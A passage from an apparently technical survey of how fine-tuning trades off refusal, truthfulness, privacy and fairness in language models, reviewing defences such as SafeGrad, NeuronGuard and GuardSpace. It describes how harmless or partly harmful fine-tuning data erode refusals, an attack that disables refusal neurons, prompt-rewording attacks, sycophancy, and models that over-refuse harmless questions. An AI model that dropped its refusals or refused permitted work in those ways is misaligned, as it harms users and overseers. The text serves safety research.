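| LoRA | harmless | 76.37 | 2.88 | 0.96 |
| Remedy | harmless | 75.09 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | mixed | 69.27 | 85.96 | 71.88 |
| LoRA | mixed | 75.41 | 55.19 | 57.51 |
| Remedy | mixed | 73.59 | 4.04 | 1.92 |

The paper gives an accuracy of 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data and therefore reports that the remedy improves accuracy by about 19 points. But the seven scores behind that figure average 68.73%, which makes the gain about 6 points. Compared with LoRA, the remedy is one or two points less accurate but prevents nearly all the damage to refusal. The choice of features matters, since AdvBench compliance on the mixed data was still 40% when 100 randomly chosen features per layer replaced the refusal features. The remedy also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,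 where it cut AdvBench compliance on the mixed data from 14% to zero.

These experiments test whether refusal survives training on commonsense questions, but not whether it survives a large gain in truthfulness, because Mahmoud and colleagues never combined the remedy with their truthfulness steering. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the remedy raised Llama's score only from 34.8% to 36.5%. LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the score to 33.2% and increased compliance with harmful requests, and it made both worse on Qwen too. The LoRA results do not fit the explanation that fine-tuning weakens refusal by suppressing hallucination.

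### From steering to gradients

Mahmoud and colleagues found a steering direction that improves truthfulness and harms refusal, but they did not measure the gradients of the two objectives during joint training. Such a direction can exist even when the gradients have a positive cosine similarity. Suppose the gradients are g₁ = (2, 1) for truthfulness and g₂ = (2, −1) for refusal. A step along (0, 1) improves truthfulness and harms refusal at the same rate, but the cosine similarity is 0.6, so training on either objective would help the other.

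Steering effects also differ from gradient conflict in that they can be asymmetric. Because g₁ · g₂ equals g₂ · g₁, a small gradient step for either objective changes the other's loss by the same amount, so the two effects cannot have opposite signs. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and measured the effect on 67. Random directions had almost no effect, whereas a third to a half of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

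Attempts to reduce hallucination in other models have had mixed effects on refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on three models. Successful reductions in hallucination mostly had few side effects, but in one setting Llama-3.1-8B also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. They draw no conclusion about the mechanism and describe side effects as depending on the combination of model, method and behaviour.

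Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, found that reducing either hallucination or vulnerability to attacks also reduced the other in two models that process images and text. Two methods for reducing hallucination lowered the success rate of attacks on the models' safeguards by 40 to 52 percentage points, and two defences against such attacks raised accuracy on hallucination tests by 11 to 15 points. Jin and colleagues report cosines above 0.93 between the gradients for the two problems, but their derivation concerns changes to the model's input, so these cosines do not show whether the two training objectives would push the weights in similar directions. The researchers also did not check whether the models refused harmless requests more often, which could explain part of the gain in safety.

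### "I don't know" and "I won't"

A model can become more truthful by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer when it would probably be wrong. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the term abstention for any refusal to answer, whether the reason is uncertainty or possible harm. If both kinds rely on the same mechanism, training a model to admit ignorance should also make it refuse more harmful requests, and training it to always attempt an answer should make it refuse fewer.

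In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of four matched prompts to test whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Each set contained a question the model could not answer, a request it should refuse and a harmless control for each. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their controls. In six models, the cosine between the two averages peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%.

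Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered Qwen3-4B along directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening one kind of abstention also affected the others, while random vectors had no effect. This steering evidence is more informative than the cosines reported by Son and colleagues, because Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They also found that a direction's cosine with the refusal direction did not help predict its effect on refusal.

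Training experiments also provide some evidence. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, training for fewer hallucinations made both models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar work in which abstaining under uncertainty reduced hallucinations and improved safety. The order of training can also matter. Son and colleagues found that models kept their general abilities when they learned to admit ignorance before learning to refuse harmful requests. The reverse order produced many safety refusals but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy.

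### Rewarding calibrated abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, train models to abstain only when they are likely to be wrong. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model would answer a question correctly with probability p, its expected reward for trying is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so abstaining pays when p is below one half. More generally, a reward of r for abstaining moves this threshold to (1 + r)/2. At r = −1, abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, so the model has nothing to lose by guessing.

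The table shows how this choice affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had access to retrieved documents. The results are percentages of all questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays when p is below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
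| 0 (TruthRL) | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Training with TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers, and the trained model still answered more questions correctly than the starting model. It abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method got right, which suggests that it had learned to recognize some questions it couldn't answer. The gain in correct answers depended on retrieval. Without retrieved documents, average accuracy across four datasets fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, while wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

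A poorly chosen reward can make a model abstain far too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models to search for information, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time. That model had no preparatory fine-tuning, so it probably got few answers right at first and received less reward on average for answering than for refusing.

The main TruthRL experiments do not include harmful requests. If abstaining from a question and refusing a harmful request share a mechanism, the model trained with a reward of −1 for abstaining, which almost never abstained, should comply with more harmful requests than the model trained with a reward of 0. Running both models on AdvBench and on harmless prompts that look dangerous would test this with little compute. Measuring whether the gradients conflict would also require a refusal objective in the same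 training run.

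## Privacy and fairness in fine-tuned language models

A model should refuse some requests for personal information, such as someone's credit card number, even if it can answer them. Training it to refuse them can make it worse at handling questions about stereotypes. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, found this effect in several models with about seven billion weights and called it a trade-off between privacy awareness and fairness awareness.

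### What the two scores measure

Awareness is the share of questions on a topic that the model handles appropriately. For a set Q of questions, it equals

(sum of g(q, a) over all q in Q) / |Q|,

where g(q, a) is 1 if the model's answer a to question q is appropriate and 0 if it is not. Another language model, MD-Judge, makes this decision. The questions come from the safety benchmark Salad-bench. One privacy question asks who lives at a certain address, and one fairness question asks whether women are dumber than men.

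Formal privacy and fairness are different properties. Differential privacy, the guarantee that DP-SGD provides, protects the training data, and group fairness compares outcomes between groups. Demographic parity, for instance, requires

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = b)

for a favourable outcome Y and any two groups a and b. A model could refuse every request for an address and still have memorised its training emails. It could also reject every stereotype and still rate loan applicants from one group lower than equally qualified applicants from another.

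In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) applied formal fairness measures to language models by having them predict people's incomes from census records. They also found that compressing a model can improve one kind of privacy while weakening another. Compressed versions of Llama-2-13B reproduced fewer email addresses from a widely used training dataset, but they disclosed more personal details from earlier in a conversation, except when the prompt included examples of such disclosures.

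A model that refused every question would probably score close to 1 on both kinds of awareness. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an appropriate answer may reflect only sensitivity to a topic, and that researchers cannot reliably distinguish this from real understanding.

### Fine-tuning on privacy and fairness examples

Qian and colleagues selected 1,000 privacy questions and 1,000 fairness questions, all with safe answers, from BeaverTails. They fine-tuned three models on the privacy examples alone, and those three plus Llama2-7B-Chat on both sets combined. The table shows the results when training updated every weight.

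| Model | Training data | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | none | 0.668 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2-7B | privacy | 0.365 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2-7B | both | 0.542 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.623 | 0.664 |
| Mistral-7B | privacy | 0.529 | 0.781 |
| Mistral-7B | both | 0.557 | 0.779 |
| Vicuna-7B | none | 0.550 | 0.376 |
| Vicuna-7B | privacy | 0.451 | 0.490 |
| Vicuna-7B | both | 0.405 | 0.530 |
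| Llama2-7B-Chat | none | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | both | 0.548 | 0.676 |

Fine-tuning improved privacy and reduced fairness in Qwen2, Mistral and Vicuna. It reduced both in Llama2, which looks like general damage. Three fine-tuning methods that use less compute also lowered both scores in Llama2, and one of them did so in Mistral and Vicuna too.

Surprisingly, fairness fell in all 16 runs that included fairness examples. If the privacy gradient were simply opposing the fairness gradient, adding fairness data should have helped consistently, but it raised the fairness score in only four of the six comparisons with privacy-only training. The combined runs also took twice as many steps per epoch, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the fairness data. The paper does not include a run on fairness examples alone, which would show whether the privacy data were responsible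 for the decline at all.

A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning weakened the caution the models had learned earlier, and the privacy examples restored it only for privacy. Privacy-only training also lowered Qwen2's score on requests for toxic content from 0.672 to 0.450. Training on privacy and general safety examples together gave an even lower score, 0.414. Apparently, even training on safe answers can make a model less safe on the topic they cover if those answers are weaker than the training they overwrite.

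### How SPIN works

To remove the conflict, Qian and colleagues propose SPIN, which changes a few weights and needs no further training. Its name stands for suppressing "coupled neurons", but the units it suppresses are individual weights. It first gives each weight W an importance score,

I = average over examples of |W · ∂ℓ/∂W|,

where ℓ is the loss −log p(answer | question). The score estimates, to first order, how much the loss on an example would change if the weight were zero.

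SPIN computes these scores separately for the fairness and privacy examples. Within each weight matrix, it selects the top fraction r for each goal and identifies the weights in both selections. It excludes any that are also in the top fraction on 128 general instruction examples, since the model may need them for ordinary tasks, then sets the remaining selected weights to zero.

For most models the fraction r was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so SPIN could zero at most about 30 weights in a 59-million-weight matrix in Mistral. The main experiments changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately.

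On Qwen2, SPIN raised fairness from 0.668 to 0.750 and privacy from 0.741 to 0.845. On Llama2, it raised fairness from 0.739 to 0.775 and privacy from 0.750 to 0.843. Mistral and Vicuna also improved on both, though Mistral's fairness rose by only 0.011. Each model's average score on six tests of general ability changed by less than one percentage point. On Qwen2, the SPIN model scored higher than every fine-tuned version on both fairness and privacy, so the decline in fairness during fine-tuning was not a trade-off in the strict sense.

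Zeroing randomly chosen weights did not reliably improve both scores, so the choice of weights matters. Two other selection methods, which use weights and activations but no gradients, also improved both scores, but by less than SPIN. Zeroing weights in the attention layers had almost no effect. General abilities declined when r exceeded about 10⁻⁵. SPIN also worked with only 100 examples, and with examples whose answers were unfair or violated privacy.

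### Whether shared weights cause the decline

Qian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning pushes the shared weights in conflicting directions. Their experiments do not test this, because they applied SPIN to the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. A direct test would be to zero the shared weights, fine-tune on privacy examples, and check whether fairness still falls.

The importance score also cannot identify a conflict, because it doesn't depend on the gradient's sign. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.4 for fairness and 0.3 for privacy. Its scores are 0.2 and 0.15, and it adds 0.12 to the dot product of the two gradients, so training on either objective would move it in the same direction. If the privacy gradient were −0.3, the weight would contribute −0.12 instead, but both scores would stay the same and SPIN would still select it.

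As further evidence, the paper reports that SPIN reduces the mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the representations of fairness and privacy questions. But the two sets of questions have no natural pairing. If they were paired arbitrarily, the true mutual information would be zero both before and after SPIN, and the measured drop would reflect something else, such as a change in how spread out the representations are.

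Greater caution could explain the improvement more simply. After SPIN, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often on both topics. More refusals would raise both awareness scores even if SPIN had decoupled nothing. The tests of general ability did not measure how often the model refused harmless questions, so they cannot rule this out. The ablations show that a few carefully chosen weights affect both behaviours, but not that these weights caused the decline during fine-tuning.

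### Side effects of general preference training

Preference training can change how a model treats privacy and stereotypes even when developers include no objective for either. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), an early controlled study, trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through either PPO or DPO. The table gives the average changes relative to the models before this training.

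| Behaviour | Change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | +150% | imitation |
| Disclosing private details | +12% | PPO or DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | −25% | imitation |
| Judging wrong actions acceptable | −31% | imitation, then PPO or DPO |
| Toxic language | negligible | – |

The increase in stereotyping and the improvement in ethics may both come from the model answering "Yes" more often. To measure stereotyping, Aaron Li and colleagues asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement and counted "Yes" as biased. To measure ethics, they asked whether an action was morally wrong, using only actions that were wrong, and counted "No" as an error. A model that always answered "Yes" would therefore get the worst possible score for stereotyping and a perfect score for ethics. They attribute the rise in bias to sycophancy, a tendency to agree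 with the user, but treat the ethics result as a real improvement. Including morally acceptable actions in the ethics test would have shown whether the model had improved or was only answering "Yes" more often.

The privacy result could also reflect obedience. In that test, the user gave the model personal details, told it to keep them private and then asked for them. Training on helpfulness may have taught the models to follow the latest request.

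The study did compare gradients, though not those of two training objectives. It estimated how each training example influenced a later behaviour with

−g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train,

where g_train and g_test are the loss gradients on the training example and the test examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Without H, this is the first-order rule for how a training step changes another loss. The method can flag examples that may have increased bias, for instance, and developers could then remove them. But Aaron Li and colleagues did not retrain without the flagged examples, so whether removing them would help is unknown.

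### Reasoning models and helpfulness training

More recent models also lose privacy protection and fairness when trained for other goals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Training on written-out reasoning raised the rate of disclosing personal details from 22% to 83% when the prompt included examples of refusing such requests. When the examples showed disclosures instead, the rate fell from 97% to 88%. Reinforcement learning with rewards for good reasoning produced the largest increase in stereotyping.

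The models trained on written-out reasoning also refused 83% of ordinary questions about right and wrong, up from 0.5%, so a general shift towards compliance cannot explain all of these results. Kini and colleagues found that models whose outputs had drifted further from the original model's often lost more trustworthiness. This fits general damage better than a specific conflict between two goals, but more intensive training could have caused both the drift and the losses.

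*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct for helpfulness impaired its judgement of when sharing information was appropriate, but left its general abilities largely intact. In the original model, the late layers shifted probability towards the option that protected privacy, and fine-tuning suppressed this shift. Fine-tuning also changed the activation direction associated with privacy in those layers and reversed it in the last one, while the direction for common sense stayed stable. These are measurements of activations rather than gradients.

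### Adding privacy to preference training

Developers can instead make privacy an explicit objective. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) added privacy pairs to a DPO training set of 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs. In each privacy pair, the rejected answer revealed an invented personal identifier and the preferred answer did not. They tested Gemma models with 270 million and two billion parameters.

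On the smaller model, raising the number of privacy pairs from 0 to 1,076 reduced accuracy on new harmlessness pairs from 46.1% to 42.7%, with a decline at every step. Helpfulness accuracy stayed at about 58%. On the larger model, harmlessness accuracy fell from 44.4% to 43.1% and then rose to 48.9%, with wide variation between runs. All these harmlessness figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had hardly learned the harmlessness objective.

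The decline on the smaller model may not come from conflict either. Adding privacy pairs reduced harmlessness pairs from half of the training pool to about a quarter, and every run lasted 100 steps, so the model trained on fewer harmlessness pairs. The researchers could have separated this effect from interference by adding the same number of unrelated pairs instead.

The privacy gains are also uncertain. Dishu Yang and colleagues measured privacy by the probability the model gave to the invented identifiers, which fell in both models. But the baseline had never seen those identifiers, so it could not have memorised them. DPO directly lowers the probability of rejected answers, and the test used the same identifiers as the training pool. The result therefore does not show that the model would protect new identifiers.

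A membership inference attack on the larger model gives better evidence. The chance that the attack ranked a random training pair above a random unused one fell from 80% to about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The improvement was inconsistent across the three kinds of pairs.

### Controlling behaviours through separate heads

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts several behaviours through different parts of the network. Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, first tried ordinary steering on Llama2-13B-Chat. Steering worked well for one behaviour at a time, but combining the steering directions for three behaviours mostly did worse than no steering.

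Their method first finds the attention heads that matter for each behaviour. It runs the model on two nearly identical prompts that call for opposite responses, copies one head's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the model's prediction changes. For each important head, it then records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the head's output during desired (+) and undesired (−) behaviour. When the model is in use, it replaces the head's output x with

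x′ = Σ₊^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2) (x − μ₋) + μ₊.

This moves outputs typical of the undesired behaviour to where desired outputs usually lie. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model handled as intended.

| Control | Corrects false premises | Declines to state preferences | Answers harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 10.8 | 67.0 |
| Merged steering directions | 71.1 | 10.0 | 63.0 |
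| Separate heads, one behaviour at a time | 89.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 |
| Separate heads, all three at once | 86.1 | 53.8 | 88.5 |

One of the last two behaviours requires more refusals and the other fewer. Seven heads were among the 50 most important for both, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Joint control still improved both behaviours, so sharing heads did not force either to get worse. On Qwen2-7B, controlling all three behaviours together worked better than controlling each alone.

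The choice of heads mattered much more for declining to state preferences than for correcting false premises. The model corrected 84.7% of false premises with randomly chosen heads and 85.2% with selected heads in the same comparison. It declined to state preferences 10.0% of the time with random heads and 62.5% with selected heads.

In a separate test, the method raised Qwen2-7B's refusal rate for private data requests from 37% to 94% when used for privacy alone, and to 88% when it also controlled how the model handled questions beyond its abilities. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama2-13B-Chat on the small set of examples used for the three original behaviours cut its privacy refusals from 100% to 36%. The fine-tuned model did no better than the original on any of those three behaviours, so the drop was probably general damage rather than a trade-off for improvement elsewhere.

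## Keeping safety training intact during later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model that already refuses dangerous requests for a narrower job, such as answering legal questions. The model is then no longer training on the safety objective, and the new training can gradually weaken its refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affects refusals in 16 combinations of four models and up to five kinds of data, training each model for one epoch with LoRA. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts from seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly, a broad set of instructions and answers, lowered it by 26 to 44 points on every model. Programming data hardly affected Qwen3-4B but cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B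 from 78.1% to 13.6%. Results from a single benchmark can also be misleading. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

### Why harmless data can erode refusal

A common explanation for why later fine-tuning weakens safety training is that a few harmless examples have gradients that oppose the safety gradient. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that these examples are sufficient to cause the damage but not necessary. It traces the damage to late layers. The fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but those layers no longer reliably trigger a refusal.

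Curvature offers another explanation. A model fresh from safety training is probably close to a minimum of its safety loss, where the gradient is nearly zero and the first-order rule predicts almost no harm from any step. After a total movement δ, the loss has changed by about

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum this cannot be negative, so movement in any direction along which the loss curves upward does damage. Task data give the model no reason to avoid those directions. Dolly may do more harm than mathematics data because every example shows the model complying with a different kind of request, which could strengthen a general tendency to comply.

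### SafeGrad

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) is for companies that fine-tune models on customer data, some of which may be harmful. The company keeps a small trusted set of harmful prompts. At each step, it computes a task gradient g_t from the customer's data and a safety gradient g_s from the trusted prompts. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the current model's, so it penalises any change in how the model responds to those prompts.

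When the task gradient g_t and the safety gradient g_s conflict (g_t · g_s < 0), SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection to the task gradient alone, which gives a gradient g_t′ orthogonal to g_s. It then steps along g_t′ + ρg_s, where ρ is the weight of the safety gradient. Along this direction, the safety objective improves at a rate of exactly ρ|g_s|², but the task objective can get worse if the safety gradient is much larger than the task gradient.

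The KL loss has an odd property at the start. The current model equals the original, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, and the first step is ordinary fine-tuning. Close to the original weights, the safety gradient is about Fδ, where F is the second-derivative matrix of the KL loss and δ is the movement so far. If the task gradient has stayed constant, then δ = −sg_t for some positive s, and

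g_t · g_s ≈ −s g_tᵀFg_t ≤ 0.

Steady progress on any task, even on harmless data, therefore conflicts with this loss as soon as it changes the model's responses to the trusted prompts, so this conflict is partly a sign that the model has already drifted.

Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all were. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples that mixed harmful answers with SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful test prompts, by the share of harmful training data. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training set, and PTST leaves out the safety instructions during training and restores them afterwards.

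| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2% |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7% |

SafeGrad was about as safe when 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when 5% was, while every other method became much less safe. It kept unsafe answers below 6% on average with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and below 4% on two other tasks, sorting news by topic and solving school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

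It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. When the gradients conflict, the SafeGrad step can also be written as

g_t + (ρ + |c| |g_t|/|g_s|) g_s,

where c is their cosine. This is a weighted sum in which the safety weight rises just enough to cancel the harm. At the default ρ of 1 and a cosine of −0.16, a plain sum would make safety worse only if the task gradient were more than six times as long as the safety gradient. It may well be, since the KL gradient is short while the model stays close to the original. But none of the main comparisons keeps the KL loss and drops the projection.

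The nearest evidence comes from runs with 20% harmful data. SafeInstr gave 32.7% unsafe answers. SafeGrad gave 11.7% when its safety loss only taught the model to imitate refusals, and 4.4% with the KL loss. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% combines the effects of the projection and of giving safety examples more weight. SafeInstr mixes 100 of them into 1,000 others, so they count for about a tenth as much as they do in SafeGrad. The further drop to 4.4% is due to the KL loss alone, which uses about twice as much memory and time.

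The KL loss also needs very few examples. With ten trusted prompts and 10% harmful data, 4.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% under imitation. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that safety gradients lie in a small number of directions and that the gradient from a single general refusal example closely matches that from a whole batch, which may explain why so few examples can be enough.

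All these runs included harmful data. Seth and colleagues independently tested a method they label SafeGrad on harmless data. It raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B after legal fine-tuning from 51.9% to 93.6%, and that of Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning on programming data from 13.6% to 89.0%. Both final rates are well above the original models' 80.3% and 78.1%, which is surprising for a method that imitates the original model. The library sometimes labels the entry "SafeGrad/Vaccine", after a quite different defence, so the numbers may not describe SafeGrad as published. They also come from single runs, and the score counts only harmful prompts, so the models may have started refusing harmless ones too. Seven other training-time defences, including AsFT, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families.

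### NeuronGuard and the random choice of gradient

Refusal often depends on a small set of neurons, so an attacker with access to the weights could disable it. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by spreading refusal over more of the network. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly identifies those neurons, switches them off and trains the model to refuse without them.

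When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, projects it against the other and adds the two. Gao and colleagues intend this to avoid favouring either goal. They state that both objectives then always make progress, but only the one whose gradient stays whole has that guarantee. The other gains

|g₁|²(1 − c²) + c|g₁||g₂|,

which is negative if g₂ is long enough.

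The two possible steps under NeuronGuard's rule add up to the plain sum plus PCGrad's step, so their average is halfway between the plain sum and PCGrad's step. The table uses the earlier example, with (1, 0) as the safety gradient and (−1.8, 2.4) as the task gradient.

| Rule | Step | Safety gain | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| NeuronGuard, average | (−0.08, 2.64) | −0.08 | 6.48 |
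| PCGrad | (0.64, 2.88) | 0.64 | 5.76 |
| SafeGrad, ρ = 1 | (1, 2.4) | 1 | 3.96 |

Random choice gives each gradient the same chance of being projected, but the longer gradient still has more influence on the direction of the update.

Gao and colleagues plot the cosine for Llama-3.1-8B on the film reviews and report conflict (a negative cosine) in "a large fraction" of steps, but they give no percentage. Unrelated gradients would also conflict in about half of all steps, so this is weak evidence of real opposition. The next table shows their ablation on the same model and task. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. The table gives it first for five attacks that reword the prompt and then for one that disables neurons.

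| Training | Task accuracy | Prompt attacks | Neuron attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 15–35% | 89% |
| NeuronGuard without projection | 59% | 10–15% | 80% |
| NeuronGuard, both gradients projected | 66% | 6–17% | 22% |
| NeuronGuard, one chosen at random | 92% | 0–1% | 4% |

The results imply that the choice of projection rule decides whether the method works at all, which is hard to explain because the successful rule's step lies, on average, halfway between those of two rules that do much worse. The task has two possible answers, so 59% is little better than guessing, whereas SafeInstr scored about 94% on the same task without projection. The version without projection also did much worse on both goals. Conflict between the two gradients cannot easily explain this, because a small step along their sum never harms both objectives at once. Instability or a poor learning rate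 for the summed loss seems more likely, and tuning that baseline would show whether the projection matters.

### Confining updates to safe directions

Null-space methods fix the permitted directions before fine-tuning starts. GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, builds on LoRA, with BA as the small trained addition to a weight matrix W. The method first runs the original model on a few hundred harmful prompts and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. It then computes C = XXᵀ. If q is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero, then

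|Xᵀq|² = qᵀCq = 0,

so q is at right angles to every recorded input. A projector P keeps only such directions, which means PX = 0. GuardSpace trains the layer in the form W′ + BAP, where W′ is the frozen part, and therefore

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

whatever values B and A take. Gradient projection limits harm only for small steps, but this identity is exact for an update of any size. If every trained layer has such a projector, the whole network responds to the recorded prompts as it did before.

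The identity depends on directions that the harmful prompts leave unused. Many layers of Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 entries, so 4,096 independent inputs would leave no null space. The 520 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used could reach that number with eight tokens each. An implementation therefore probably has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate. Using too few prompts also weakens the protection. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 4–6% with more than about 220.

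Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, using data that was 10% unsafe. The share of unsafe answers averaged 40.5% with ordinary LoRA, 8.1% with AsFT and 2.4% with GuardSpace. The GuardSpace figure was the same as before fine-tuning, and its task accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other two methods. On the mathematics task, raising the share of unsafe data from zero to 20% increased unsafe answers from 8.8% to 60.0% with LoRA and from 2.4% to 20.8% with AsFT. With GuardSpace, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%.

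GuardSpace also starts its trainable weights from the components of W that matter least on harmful prompts. This starting point did little by itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept it but removed the projector, unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. GuardSpace's advantage was smaller on Gemma-2-9B-IT, where both it and SafeInstr gave 2.8% unsafe answers, but SafeInstr solved 76.2% of the mathematics problems and GuardSpace solved 70.2%.

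Other methods subtract the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and treat the main directions of the difference as a safety subspace. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two of them. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the weight update onto the subspace wherever the two differ too much. AsFT keeps each training step aligned with the subspace.

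Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind such methods on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. The supposed safety directions seem to be ones in which any training has a large effect, good or bad.

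This result applies less directly to GuardSpace, which takes its directions from activations and restricts training from the start. But Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping directions, so blocking every direction that harmful prompts activate should also block some useful learning. The loss was small on Zhang and colleagues' three narrow tasks, but it might be larger with broader training.

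### First-order protection on a sample of prompts

The guarantee behind gradient projection has two limits, which follow from the rule itself. Suppose d is a projected task step of length 1, at right angles to the safety gradient. The safety loss on the sampled prompts then changes by

−η(g_s · d) + ½η²dᵀHd = ½η²dᵀHd.

The projection removes the first term and leaves the second. Let h be the largest curvature and D the total distance that training covers. If the developer recomputes the safety gradient at every step, as SafeGrad does, there are D/η steps and the accumulated damage is at most about ½hηD, which shrinks with the step size. If the developer computes the gradient once and reuses it, the bound is ½hD², which doesn't depend on the step size.

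*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from the reverse situation, in which safety training comes second and threatens general abilities. Its method, OGPSA, computes a gradient for each ability from 100 to 200 examples and removes the component of the safety gradient that lies in their span. Ordinary DPO on safety data lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy was 3.4% when OGPSA recomputed the protected directions every five steps, 2.9% when it did so every ten and 1.5% when it never did. All of these scores are low, but the pattern is consistent with the bounds.

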